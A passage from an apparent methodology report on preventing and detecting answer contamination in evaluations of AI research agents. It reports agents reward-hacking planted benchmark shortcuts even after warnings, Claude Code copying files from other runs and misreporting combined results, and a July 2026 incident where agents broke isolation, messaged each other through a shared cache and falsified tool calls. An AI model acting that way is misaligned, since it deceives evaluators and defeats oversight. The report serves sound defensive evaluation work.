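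| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its correct answer | A language model read the page and looked for the exact question paired with the answer |

The first-level patterns are so broad that they include all of GitHub and any address containing "test" or "quiz", so many matches may have been harmless. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions with such a match than on questions without one. The detector for explicit answers was more reliable. When people checked its results on 160 questions, it had found 83 percent of the leaks with no false alarms.

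The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, and to between 1 and 8 percent of the questions in each of the other five benchmarks. It got about 95 percent of the leaked MedMCQA questions right and about 85 percent of the rest. Leaving out the leaked questions would therefore lower its MedMCQA score by only two or three points, although the leaked answers could have raised the score by more than that if those questions were unusually hard.

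The study reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percent, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. That figure probably comes from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8 percent, with its score on the 77 that had no suspicious search results, 20.8 percent. But the detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. Even if the agent would have missed all three without those answers, they raised its score by only 2 percentage points. The rest of the gap may be because the 77 questions were harder.

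Finding an answer clearly changed what the agent did next. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19 percent of the time just before it retrieved an explicit answer and 79 percent just after. These figures overstate the jump because the researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't always raise an agent's score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without it, so the leaks had little room to improve its score. They could help an agent much more on a research problem it can't already solve.

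### Why research runs are more exposed

The medical agent took between 6 and 16 steps per question on average, while an ML research agent may work for a day. If one search in 500 returns a page that reveals the withheld method, and searches are independent, an agent that makes five searches has a 1 percent chance of finding it and one that makes 300 has a 45 percent chance. Real searches build on one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

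Many downloads that a researcher needs can also contain the answer. A newer version of a software library may include the withheld method as a ready-made option. A dataset's web page may list the best published results with links to their code. A library of pretrained models may contain the model trained for the paper.

Leaks are also harder to define in ML research. In the medical study, an explicit answer was a page with the exact question and its correct answer, which a program can look for. But a paper describing a withheld ML method may share no wording with the task. Agents are also supposed to find useful methods in the literature, so it is acceptable for one to read an old paper on averaging model weights and apply the technique to its classifier. Finding the withheld paper contaminates the result. Many cases fall in between, such as a survey that summarizes the withheld method in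 two sentences, or an earlier paper that proposes nearly the same thing. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should decide which sources are off limits.

A leaked program probably helps an agent much more than a leaked idea. ResearchGym's agent fell short of the published results even with hints, but the hints contained no code, so this is little evidence about how an agent would perform if it downloaded the working program behind those results.

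### Open web, filtered web or offline snapshot

Evaluators who want agents to be able to read the literature have three main options.

| Policy | What it lets through | What research ability it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Everything, including the withheld paper, its code and later work based on it | None |
| Filtered web | Copies missing from the block list, and pages with wrong dates | Using the newest papers and software documentation |
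| Offline snapshot | Whatever the evaluator put in the archive, including any answer overlooked there | Following new work, and finding data or tools that the evaluator did not anticipate |

Open web access is the best choice for a question that has no public answer, such as the ones Kirgis and colleagues took from unpublished papers. Finding related work is then part of the ability being tested. But if a task is built from a published paper, open web access nearly gives the agent the answer.

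ResearchGym filters agents' web access with a date limit and a list of 160 blocked addresses, about 32 for each of its five source papers. The list includes 57 preprint pages, 31 mirrors and archived copies, and 16 code repositories. Blocking only each paper's main page would leave nearly all of these addresses open.

The date limit matters as much as the block list. Garikaparthi and colleagues give it as October 2024 in one place and December 31, 2024 in another. Two of the five papers appeared online in late October 2024, so under the later limit, only the block list would keep an agent from finding them. Some agents also come with their own search tools. Claude Code's lets an evaluator block addresses but not filter by date, so an agent could still find a later blog post about a withheld method.

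A filter has to cover every route to the web. ResearchGym's agents had the search tool and access keys for a database of papers, a library of pretrained models and the competition site Kaggle. Filtering only the search tool may leave a blocked paper available through one of the others.

Filtering doesn't seem to have hindered ResearchGym's agents much. Garikaparthi and colleagues worried that the date limit might hide documentation needed for debugging, but they saw no case of this. However, their agents rarely searched the literature, even though the instructions strongly encouraged it. The runs therefore barely tested what the filter lets through or blocks.

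FrontierMath Erdős gives the agent an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, which Adamczewski and Bloom took from an existing collection. The agent misses about four years of partial results, but this may not matter much yet, because access to the archive made no difference to accuracy in tests on a different set of open conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom included the archive anyway because future models may make better use of it.

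### What an ML snapshot would need

Besides papers, an ML archive would have to include code repositories, software packages with their documentation, datasets and pretrained models, all in the versions that existed on a chosen date. If a repository contains later changes, the evaluator would also have to remove its stored history.

Each task needs its own cutoff date for the archive the agent can search. ResearchGym's five source papers first appeared as preprints between October 2024 and June 2025. An archive that ended at the start of October 2024 would exclude all five, but an agent working on the newest task would lose eight months of legitimate literature. The evaluator could instead label every item with its date and, for each task, hide the items past that task's cutoff. The same cutoff should apply to language models in the archive, since a newer model may have trained on the source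 paper and the agent could ask it for ideas.

An agent trained in 2026 may write code for newer library versions than the archive contains and spend hours on errors that have little to do with research. ResearchGym reduces this problem by installing and testing the software each task needs in advance.

The choice of data is harder. The published solution to ResearchGym's materials-science task was to collect thousands of documents from the web and train a model on them. An agent with an offline archive can't do this unless the evaluator includes suitable documents. But an archive with exactly the documents that the published solution used would give the agent a hint. The evaluator would need to add a lot of irrelevant material as well, or accept that the test excludes this kind of research.

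A curated archive can still contain the answers. The search-time contamination study also tested Valyu, a commercial agent that searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Valyu visited no pages with leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions based on PubMed abstracts, it found leaked answers for either 65 or 78 (the paper gives both figures). An archive of ML papers would have the same weakness for tasks made from ML papers, so before using one, the evaluator has to search it for each withheld method.

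For a task with a withheld method, an offline archive is still the safest of the three policies. It also makes comparisons fairer, because every agent searches the same material in every run. An evaluator who doesn't have the resources to build one could reasonably use a filtered web, as long as somebody checks what the agents read.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Giving agents open access and telling them not to look for the answer would be much easier than restricting their access, but Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control because the evaluation would then depend on whether the agent being tested obeys them. An experiment with planted shortcuts supports their position.

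*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three small prediction tasks with artificial data. Each task had training data, a public test set where agents could check their scores, and a hidden test set. The researchers planted a shortcut that raised the public score but did not help on the hidden set.

In the first task, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one user. The number to predict is

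*y* = *β*·*x* + *b* + noise,

where *x* is a list of 50 measurements, *β* is a list of weights that the agent can learn, and *b* is an offset specific to each user and unrelated to the measurements. The same users appear in the training data and the public test set. An agent can therefore average a user's known values to recover *b* instead of predicting from *x* alone. The hidden set has new users, so this no longer works. In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so nothing can beat 50 percent on the hidden set except by luck.

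Seven agents completed 180 runs each, and two language models judged whether each submission was "reward hacking", meaning it raised the score in a way that would not carry over to new data. On average, the judges flagged 57.1 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping sources. The warning lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

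Some of this was arguably not cheating. Averaging a user's past values is sensible if the same users will appear again, as they did in the public set, and the agents' stated goal was to get the best score on that set. The rate was 82.5 percent on that task and 72.5 percent on the one with near-copies, but only 16.3 percent on the coin-flip task, where a gain is much harder to defend. The results with the warning are more troubling because those agents had been told that such shortcuts were invalid.

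More specific rules may work better. In a few preliminary runs, Prasad and colleagues had agents improve small language models. Under the original rules, which explicitly banned training on the test questions, agents cheated in none of the four runs. With four of those rules removed, they cheated in four of five. The runs differed in model and time limit, so this is only suggestive. Clear rules are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on them.

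BAITBENCH's hidden test sets are good at exposing these shortcuts. In the two tasks that involve predicting a number, the median increase in error from the public set to the hidden one was 1.005 for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges had access to these scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A method copied from a paper would still pass a hidden test, just as a remembered one does, so the evaluator has to look at what the agent did to detect the copying.

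### Inspecting the log

Nobody can closely read every log from a day-long run, since a single ResearchGym run can process tens of millions of tokens (pieces of text). Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore built an inspection agent, based on GPT-5, that examines each run after it ends.

The inspector first reads the task to learn what a legitimate result would look like. It then looks for signs that the experiments took place, such as training logs and saved models, and traces each reported score back to the file that produced it. It compares the grading program with the original, searches for scores typed directly into the code, and reads the agent's messages to judge whether any violation was deliberate. Finally, it marks the run as passed, suspicious or in need of human review.

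Apart from six doctored test logs, the inspector judged 40 runs, some of them incomplete. It passed 13, marked 11 as suspicious and sent 16 for review. The researchers checked the suspicious runs by hand and found cheating in all of them, though they warn that the inspector may have missed other cases. Each inspection cost about 60 cents.

The runs sent for review also need careful reading. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe two cases of cheating by Claude Code. In one, the agent copied files from earlier runs. In the other, it combined the best results from two incompatible versions of its model and reported them as one method. Yet the inspector marked none of Claude Code's seven runs as suspicious and sent six for review, so an evaluator who treated "needs review" as a pass could easily miss such cases.

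The inspector's instructions cover invented results, altered graders and files taken from other runs, but not whether the agent read about the withheld method online. An evaluator could add this check by giving the inspector a description of the method and a list of every page and file the agent opened. The inspector would then note when the agent first came across the method and whether its code changed afterward. A person would still have to judge doubtful cases, such as when the agent read a similar paper after it had already proposed the method.

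### Reporting each run

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and the hosting site Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail against a capable system, so even a well-designed container may fail. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the container's boundary from outside. An agent that can get out of its container may also be able to alter the log inside it.

An agent can find the answer in only one of three attempts at the same task, so the evaluator has to report whether it did so in each run. This is especially important when the headline result is the best of several runs. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of finding the withheld method in each run, there is a 27 percent chance that it will find it in at least one of three, and that run is likely to have the highest score.

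Angulo and colleagues propose a short record to accompany every published score. For leaks during the run, the record covers network access, cleaning of the environment, log review and monitoring of the boundary. The evaluator may write "unknown" but should give a reason. An invented record for three runs of the image-classifier task might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fresh container for each run, no repository history, two people searched the files for the withheld method |
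| Network | Filtered web, with the date limit and block list published |
| Log review | An inspection agent read all three logs, and a person checked every page the agents opened |
| Boundary | A separate machine recorded all connections and found none that were unauthorized |
| Run 1 | No leak found, final accuracy 76% |
| Run 2 | Opened a blog post describing the withheld method after 9 hours, final accuracy 82% |
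| Run 3 | No leak found, final accuracy 75% |

With the record, the evaluator can report 76 percent as the best clean result and publish the contaminated 82 percent run separately. Otherwise, readers would have no reason to doubt the higher score. If the agent saved its work regularly, the evaluator can also grade the last version saved before the agent opened the blog post. That score would include no help from the post, but it may understate what the agent could have done in 24 hours because it reflects only nine hours of work.

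Few evaluators fully report how they control a model's access to answers during a test. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 documents describing tests in which the model had some way to acquire answers, and only one fully reported the controls.

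## Combining the strategies in one ML research evaluation

Suppose an evaluator can run at most 12 tasks to test whether AI agents can improve a training method. In a typical task, the agent gets a program that trains an image classifier. The agent may change the loss function, optimizer or training schedule, but not the data or the network size. None of the five strategies is enough for this evaluation by itself. The table compares them by the leak routes that Angulo and colleagues describe.

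| Strategy | Routes it closes | Does it survive the move to ML research? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, unpublished problems | The problem itself, and outcomes that are not yet public | Yes, until the source paper comes out | Experts' time for writing and grading |
| Problems newer than the model | The same two, but only for models trained earlier | Partly. It avoids leaks, but yields too few tasks to detect them | Building new tasks quickly and repeatedly |
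| Changed details | Memorized answers, and some familiar patterns | Weakly, because a remembered method usually still works | Rerunning and retuning every baseline |
| Private test set with few scores | The problem itself | Well for test data, less well for whole tasks | A secure server, and fewer outside checks |
| Unsolved problems | The problem itself and its outcome, until someone solves it | Yes, in the form of records to beat | Repeated training runs and expert judgment of novelty |

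No strategy in the table stops an agent from finding an answer during the run, and none reliably deals with the published sources behind a problem. The evaluator therefore has to combine several strategies and control each run.

### What the score should show

The evaluator should first write down the claim the evaluation will test, because it determines what counts as a leak. Here the claim might be that an agent with 24 hours on one GPU can find a change to the training method that beats the best known method after equal tuning. The agent may use any published technique, but it must not have seen the solution the evaluator is withholding. An evaluator who only wanted to measure engineering skill could use public tasks, which would be much cheaper.

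The claim also needs a strong baseline. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs in which agents trained language models to do better on a benchmark, and found that agents improved on the base model on all seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's GSM8K score from 10 to 65 percent within four hours. Beating the starting program therefore shows little. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents did similar work, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, while the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models averaged 51.1 percent. The agents had improved the base models substantially, so whether this result looks like a success depends on the baseline. If a standard recipe with no new idea passes the evaluator's test in a trial run, the baseline is too weak.

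It also helps to ask colleagues to predict the results before the runs begin, as Kirgis et al. did with twelve of their coauthors. Otherwise people can easily decide afterward that they had expected the outcome.

### Choosing the 12 tasks

Unpublished research projects are probably the best source. Each project provides a working method that the evaluator can use as a reference solution, and researchers who know the problem well enough to judge an agent's attempt. The evaluator could approach a dozen groups that plan to submit papers in a few months. If most of the tasks came from one group, they would probably share datasets, code and habits of thought, and a dozen tasks might provide little more information than three or four.

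An evaluator could instead use open problems, which don't require a finished human solution. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents 15 recent scientific papers with their code and data, and asks them to pursue an open question from each. It replaces the reference solution with lists of yes-or-no questions based on a scientist's conditions for success. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents made 135 submissions, which GPT-6 Astra graded four times each. None passed all three stages of grading, and only 21 passed the first, which covers research integrity. A submission fails a stage if it fails any item that counts, so agents may have made progress that these results don't reflect. But if every agent scores zero, the evaluator can't tell them apart. A short pilot with one agent should reveal this problem before the evaluator pays for all 12 tasks.

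Tasks can also come from researchers' everyday work. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) has 75 tasks built from researchers' recorded sessions with AI agents, including the unfinished files and failed attempts in their folders. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on 66.2 percent of tasks. The tasks test whether an agent can usefully assist on somebody else's project, for example by repairing a training script without changing the method. They don't test whether the agent can find a better method by itself.

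### Searching for solutions that already exist

A FrontierMath author missed a 2011 preprint, and First Proof dropped candidate problems after models found the answers in the literature. The evaluator should give each question to two or three models with web search, under zero data retention, and ask them to find existing solutions. An outside specialist should check what the models find, because the project's own researchers are most likely to believe that their idea is new, though relying only on them would be quicker.

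The evaluator should drop a task because its answer is public, not because a model did well on it. Dropping tasks that models do well on would skew the set toward hard tasks, as happened with First Proof. Some tasks will have public answers and others will have broken code, so it is sensible to start with about 16 candidates. If several agents later open the same old paper in their first hour and then nearly match the reference solution, the search for public answers probably missed something.

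### Secrecy and web access

The agent needs the task description, the starting code and the training data, and its model's provider will receive much of this as the agent works. Neither the agent nor the provider should receive the reference solution, the final test data or the grading code. The engineers who check the tasks need access to everything, under a nondisclosure agreement. Testing a model can also leak the test data. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

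An evaluator who uses unpublished papers also has to ask the authors which AI tools they used. Authors who wrote their paper with a commercial assistant may have sent the method to the company whose model the evaluator wants to test. The company may not have trained on it, but the evaluator can't check.

The evaluator could publish the tasks immediately, but then they could be used for only one round. If the tasks stay private, the evaluator can place a canary, a distinctive and meaningless string, in the reference solution to help reveal a leak. If the string appears in an agent's log, the agent has accessed a file it should not have.

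Agents can have open web access as long as no source paper is public. Once a paper appears, the evaluator has to replace web access for its task with a dated offline archive or retire the task. If the log contains a page that describes the withheld method and is newer than the task, the evaluator waited too long to do this.

The evaluator also has to keep the runs separate. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another through a shared cache of software packages and used it to exchange messages, according to the investigation that Angulo and colleagues summarize. If all the runs in this evaluation download software through one shared cache, one agent could leave results there for the next, so each run should have its own cache.

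### Interim and final scores

The scores that guide the agent should be separate from its final score, as in ARC-AGI-2. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents choose training data for language models over five rounds. They receive results on proxy tests after each round, and their final score comes from different benchmarks. For the image classifier, the evaluator could use the interim and final splits described earlier. The final test should also include a second dataset, since an improvement to a training method should work on more than one dataset.

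ResearchGym was less strict, since agents could call the grader for each part of a task. This probably did little harm, because GPT-5 made only about eight attempts at the main part of each task, but a more persistent agent could make hundreds. It would take even less work to give the agent only training data and let it set some aside for its own checks. This would not compromise the final score, but poor checks may lead the agent to waste hours. With either arrangement, a large drop from the interim score to the final one is a warning sign.

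Evaluators need to test the grader before the first official run. Lin and colleagues check their language-model judge by giving it an empty submission, which should score near zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete, which should score well below real work. An ML evaluator can likewise submit an untrained network and a program that prints a made-up accuracy.

### Rerunning the baselines

The evaluator should rerun the baselines and the withheld method on the machines the agents will use, with the same number of tuning trials for each. Copying the numbers from the papers would save hundreds of GPU-hours per task, but those numbers also depend on the authors' hardware, software versions and tuning. If the withheld method doesn't reproduce its reported gain, or if just tuning the old method achieves most of that gain, the task can't support the claim.

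Using 12 tasks also raises the chance of at least one false positive. If the agent's programs were all exactly as good as the best baselines, and each had to beat its baseline at *p* < 0.01, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. Requiring *p* < 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each task keeps the overall chance below 5 percent. In the earlier example, with a 0.4-point gain and noise of 0.3 points, this stricter threshold raises the number of training runs for each program from 12 to about 14.

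### Fixing the runs and the budget

An agent may find a good idea in one run and miss it in the next, so the evaluator should set the number of runs in advance and report all of them. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks in AI research and development. On a 0-to-1 scale, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in average score but 0.122 when only the best of three runs counted. Many weaker models sometimes reached a good solution, but less consistently.

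Testing an agent three times on each of 12 tasks takes 36 runs, or 864 GPU-hours if each run uses one GPU for 24 hours. The models that Li and colleagues tested cost between $3.90 and $89.90 per run on average, so model calls for 36 runs would cost roughly $140 to $3,240. The cost could be higher because their runs lasted at most 12 hours, not 24.

Training the agent's final program adds a second source of randomness. To account for this, *ParetoRSI-Gym* trains with three seeds for its two main agents and reports the average. It also limits each round to 15 million training tokens and 40,000 examples, so an agent can't win just by using more data. The harness should also stay fixed. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave more consistent results with their developers' own harnesses than with a shared one, although their best scores hardly changed.

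Letting each agent run until it stops improving would better show what it can do, but comparisons would then partly reflect how many resources each agent used. With a fixed budget, the evaluator should check whether scores were still rising at the end. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5's progress on ResearchGym mostly stopped after about nine hours. If an agent is still improving after 24 hours, its score is a lower bound on its ability.

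### Planning for replacement

The 12 source papers will probably come out within months, so the evaluator should plan the second set of tasks before using the first. The evaluator could replace four tasks every few months and also run the older agents on the new tasks. Without those extra runs, it would be unclear whether scores rose because the agents were better or because the tasks were easier. Keeping the same 12 tasks for years would make comparisons simpler, but later models could be trained on the papers. If a new model scores much higher than older ones on tasks whose papers are public but barely higher on the others, the evaluator has probably kept some tasks too long, although 12 tasks are too few to prove it.

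Garikaparthi and colleagues tuned their agent on three separate development tasks to avoid fitting it to the official ones. The evaluator could use some of the candidates it rejects for having public solutions as development tasks.

### What 12 tasks cannot establish

An evaluator may want to use some of the tasks to test for contamination by comparing exposed tasks with fresh ones, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions such comparisons need. For two separate groups of tasks, with one pass-or-fail run per task, it becomes

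*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *n* is the number of tasks in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the agent's true success rates on exposed and fresh tasks. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Then

50% against 40%: *n* = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385

55% against 25%: *n* = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.1875) / 0.30² ≈ 38.

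Reliably detecting a leak that raised the success rate from 25 to 55 percent would take 76 tasks. With six exposed and six fresh tasks, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if the agent solves at least five more exposed tasks than fresh ones. A leak of that size would produce such a gap about 4 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore make all 12 tasks fresh, because the comparison would almost certainly miss even a leak this large.

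The success rate is also imprecise. If the agent beats the best baseline on 5 of 12 tasks, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 72 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual error bars, based on a normal approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if the agent succeeded on all 12 tasks, the usual formula would give error bars of zero width, while the exact interval runs from 74 to 100 percent.

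Rare abilities are even harder to measure. Li and colleagues had language models help judge the best solution from each model on each task, and only 3 of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. At that rate, an agent working on 12 tasks would have about a 13 percent chance of producing at least one novel method. Finding none would also be compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent.

However, 12 tasks may be enough to show that an agent can sometimes improve a training method. A single task shows this if the agent clearly beats a well-tuned baseline, repeated training confirms the gain, and the logs show no leak.

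### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Running the same 12 tasks many more times is easier than finding new ones, but it helps much less. Miller divides the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

*B* measures how much the agent's true ability varies between tasks, and *W* measures how much its score varies between runs of the same task. There are *n* tasks, with *K* runs of each. More runs per task reduce only the contribution of *W*, while more tasks reduce the contributions of both *B* and *W*.

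The table applies this to a comparison between two agents on the same tasks, scored from 0 to 1. It assumes the true difference between the agents varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.25, and each agent's score varies between runs by 0.2. The last column gives the average difference the evaluator would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per agent | Detectable difference |
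|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 0.21 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.20 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.10 |

Three runs per task are clearly better than one, but going from three to ten gains little. Spreading 120 runs over 40 or 120 tasks would be far more informative than doing ten runs on each of 12 tasks. The figures for 12 tasks are slightly optimistic because they rely on the normal approximation.

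The case against more runs is even stronger for contamination. If a model trained on the paper behind a task, that knowledge is available in every run. An evaluator who ran one exposed and one fresh task 38 times each might establish that the agent does better on the exposed task, but it might also be the easier of the two.

Splitting tasks into parts doesn't solve the problem either. ResearchGym's 39 sub-tasks come from only five papers, and a leak of one paper could affect every sub-task drawn from it. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger.

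Measuring reliability still requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even though the benchmark has 500 tasks. Many runs of a single task are also the right design for studying how an agent behaves on that task, which is why *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing it tested 52 times on one task.

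### Evidence besides the score

Since statistics can't rule out contamination in a set this small, the evaluator has to look at individual runs. Logs are the best place to start, because the evaluator already has them and needs no help from the model's developer. A reviewer can check whether the agent found only a mention of the source project, a description of it, or the withheld method itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* uses three similar levels. But agents can falsify what appears in the logs. Angulo and colleagues report that, by the estimate of investigators of the July 2026 incident, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7 percent of the transcripts. Most of what the investigators found was conspicuous, but an outside record of network connections would be harder for an agent to alter.

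The evaluator can also test whether the model has memorized the answer. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce astrophysics papers, had models predict the results without tools for running code. They got fewer than 9 percent right, although this is not a strict upper limit on contamination, according to the paper. In the image-classifier task, the evaluator could ask the model, without tools, which change to the training method would help most and what settings it would use. An exact learning rate and schedule from the unpublished project would be much stronger evidence of a leak than a correct general idea, which might be a good guess.

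Deliberately contaminating a run can show how much a leak would matter, as Garikaparthi and colleagues' hints did. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint and planned the right kind of generative model, but its program never produced any of the artificial experiences it was supposed to learn from. The average return was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the published method. Knowing the idea barely helped that agent on this task. An evaluator should repeat the test with each new agent.

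Paired variants, such as the museum-insect version of the image task, make each task its own control. If changing the dataset made no difference, the agent would close a smaller share of the gap between baseline and reference solution on the new version in about half the pairs. With 12 pairs, it would have to do worse on the new version in at least 10 for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5 percent level. With fewer than six pairs, no result could reach that level. Each pair requires new baselines, so this evaluator might only be able to build four and would have to treat them as case studies.

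Finally, somebody has to judge whether the agent's method is new. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses a program to find the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and a language model scores the differences from 0 to 4 on each of six aspects, such as the learning strategy. This could save experts a lot of reading, but experts should probably make the final judgment. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested language models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated. The models often gave reasons similar to the experts' but reached inaccurate verdicts.

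Experts also need to see the code, because a method's name can be misleading. On ResearchGym's task of matching images and text, agents proposed methods called MADER, ASC, DMFCA and CORA. All four relied on the same basic idea of making the model's predictions more confident. Two experts per task would be reasonable, one from the project and one from outside.

### What to publish with the score

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields for each published score. The first gives results for different kinds of task, and the second describes the agent program, its budget and the number of attempts. The third covers the five contamination routes, and the fourth states whether others can generate new tasks by the same procedure. A completed form for this evaluation might look like this (the details are invented).

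| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kinds of task | Six image tasks and six language tasks, with every result and an interval for each group |
| Agent and budget | Named harness and version, 24 hours on one GPU, $100 of model calls, three runs per task, average reported |
| The problem itself | Controlled. The tasks and reference solutions have never been online |
| Its source | Unknown (unverifiable). Two groups wrote their papers with commercial AI assistants |
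| A later outcome | Controlled. No source paper was public before the last run ended |
| A familiar pattern | Unknown (not assessed). Only four tasks have a changed version |
| An answer acquired during the run | Controlled. Separate containers and caches, all 36 logs reviewed, connections recorded from outside |
| New tasks | Construction guide published. Scores are not comparable after June 2027 |

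The form allows "unknown" because evaluators often can't inspect a model's training data, and requiring a definite answer would penalize those who answer honestly. An evaluator who writes "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the company could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. If nobody checked, a reader can reasonably ask the evaluator to do so, but if outsiders couldn't know, only the developer can provide the answer.

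For answers acquired during the run, "controlled" means that the evaluator has dealt with every route open to the agent, including leftover files, the web and escape from the container. Angulo and colleagues give this status in one of their own sample records because the network was off and people had reviewed the logs. But nobody had monitored the container's boundary, so under their rule the correct entry is "unknown".

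The form doesn't cover statistical uncertainty, which it leaves to other reporting standards, or flaws in the grader, so the evaluator should report both separately. The evaluator should also publish the seeds, logs and novelty reviews once the tasks are retired. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any check for novelty.

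Outsiders may still disagree about what a report says. When two coders applied the form's categories to 29 documents, their agreement on the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One coder later repeated five documents and agreed with their own earlier work at 0.84. The lowest scores are partly due to how the measure corrects for chance. On two items the coders gave the same answer for 79 percent of documents but scored 0.00, because almost every answer was "absent" and they would have agreed as often by chance. The rarity of other answers doesn't explain the score of 0.24 on the item about answers acquired during a run. A clarification during the study changed both coders' answers but didn't bring them into agreement.

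The coders interpreted documents that other people had written without the form in mind. Evaluators who describe their own work should find the form easier to fill in, but Angulo and colleagues have not tested this. Until someone does, an entry such as "controlled" should come with the facts behind it, including who read the logs and which connections the outside monitor recorded, so that readers who would have chosen a different label can see why the evaluators chose this one.
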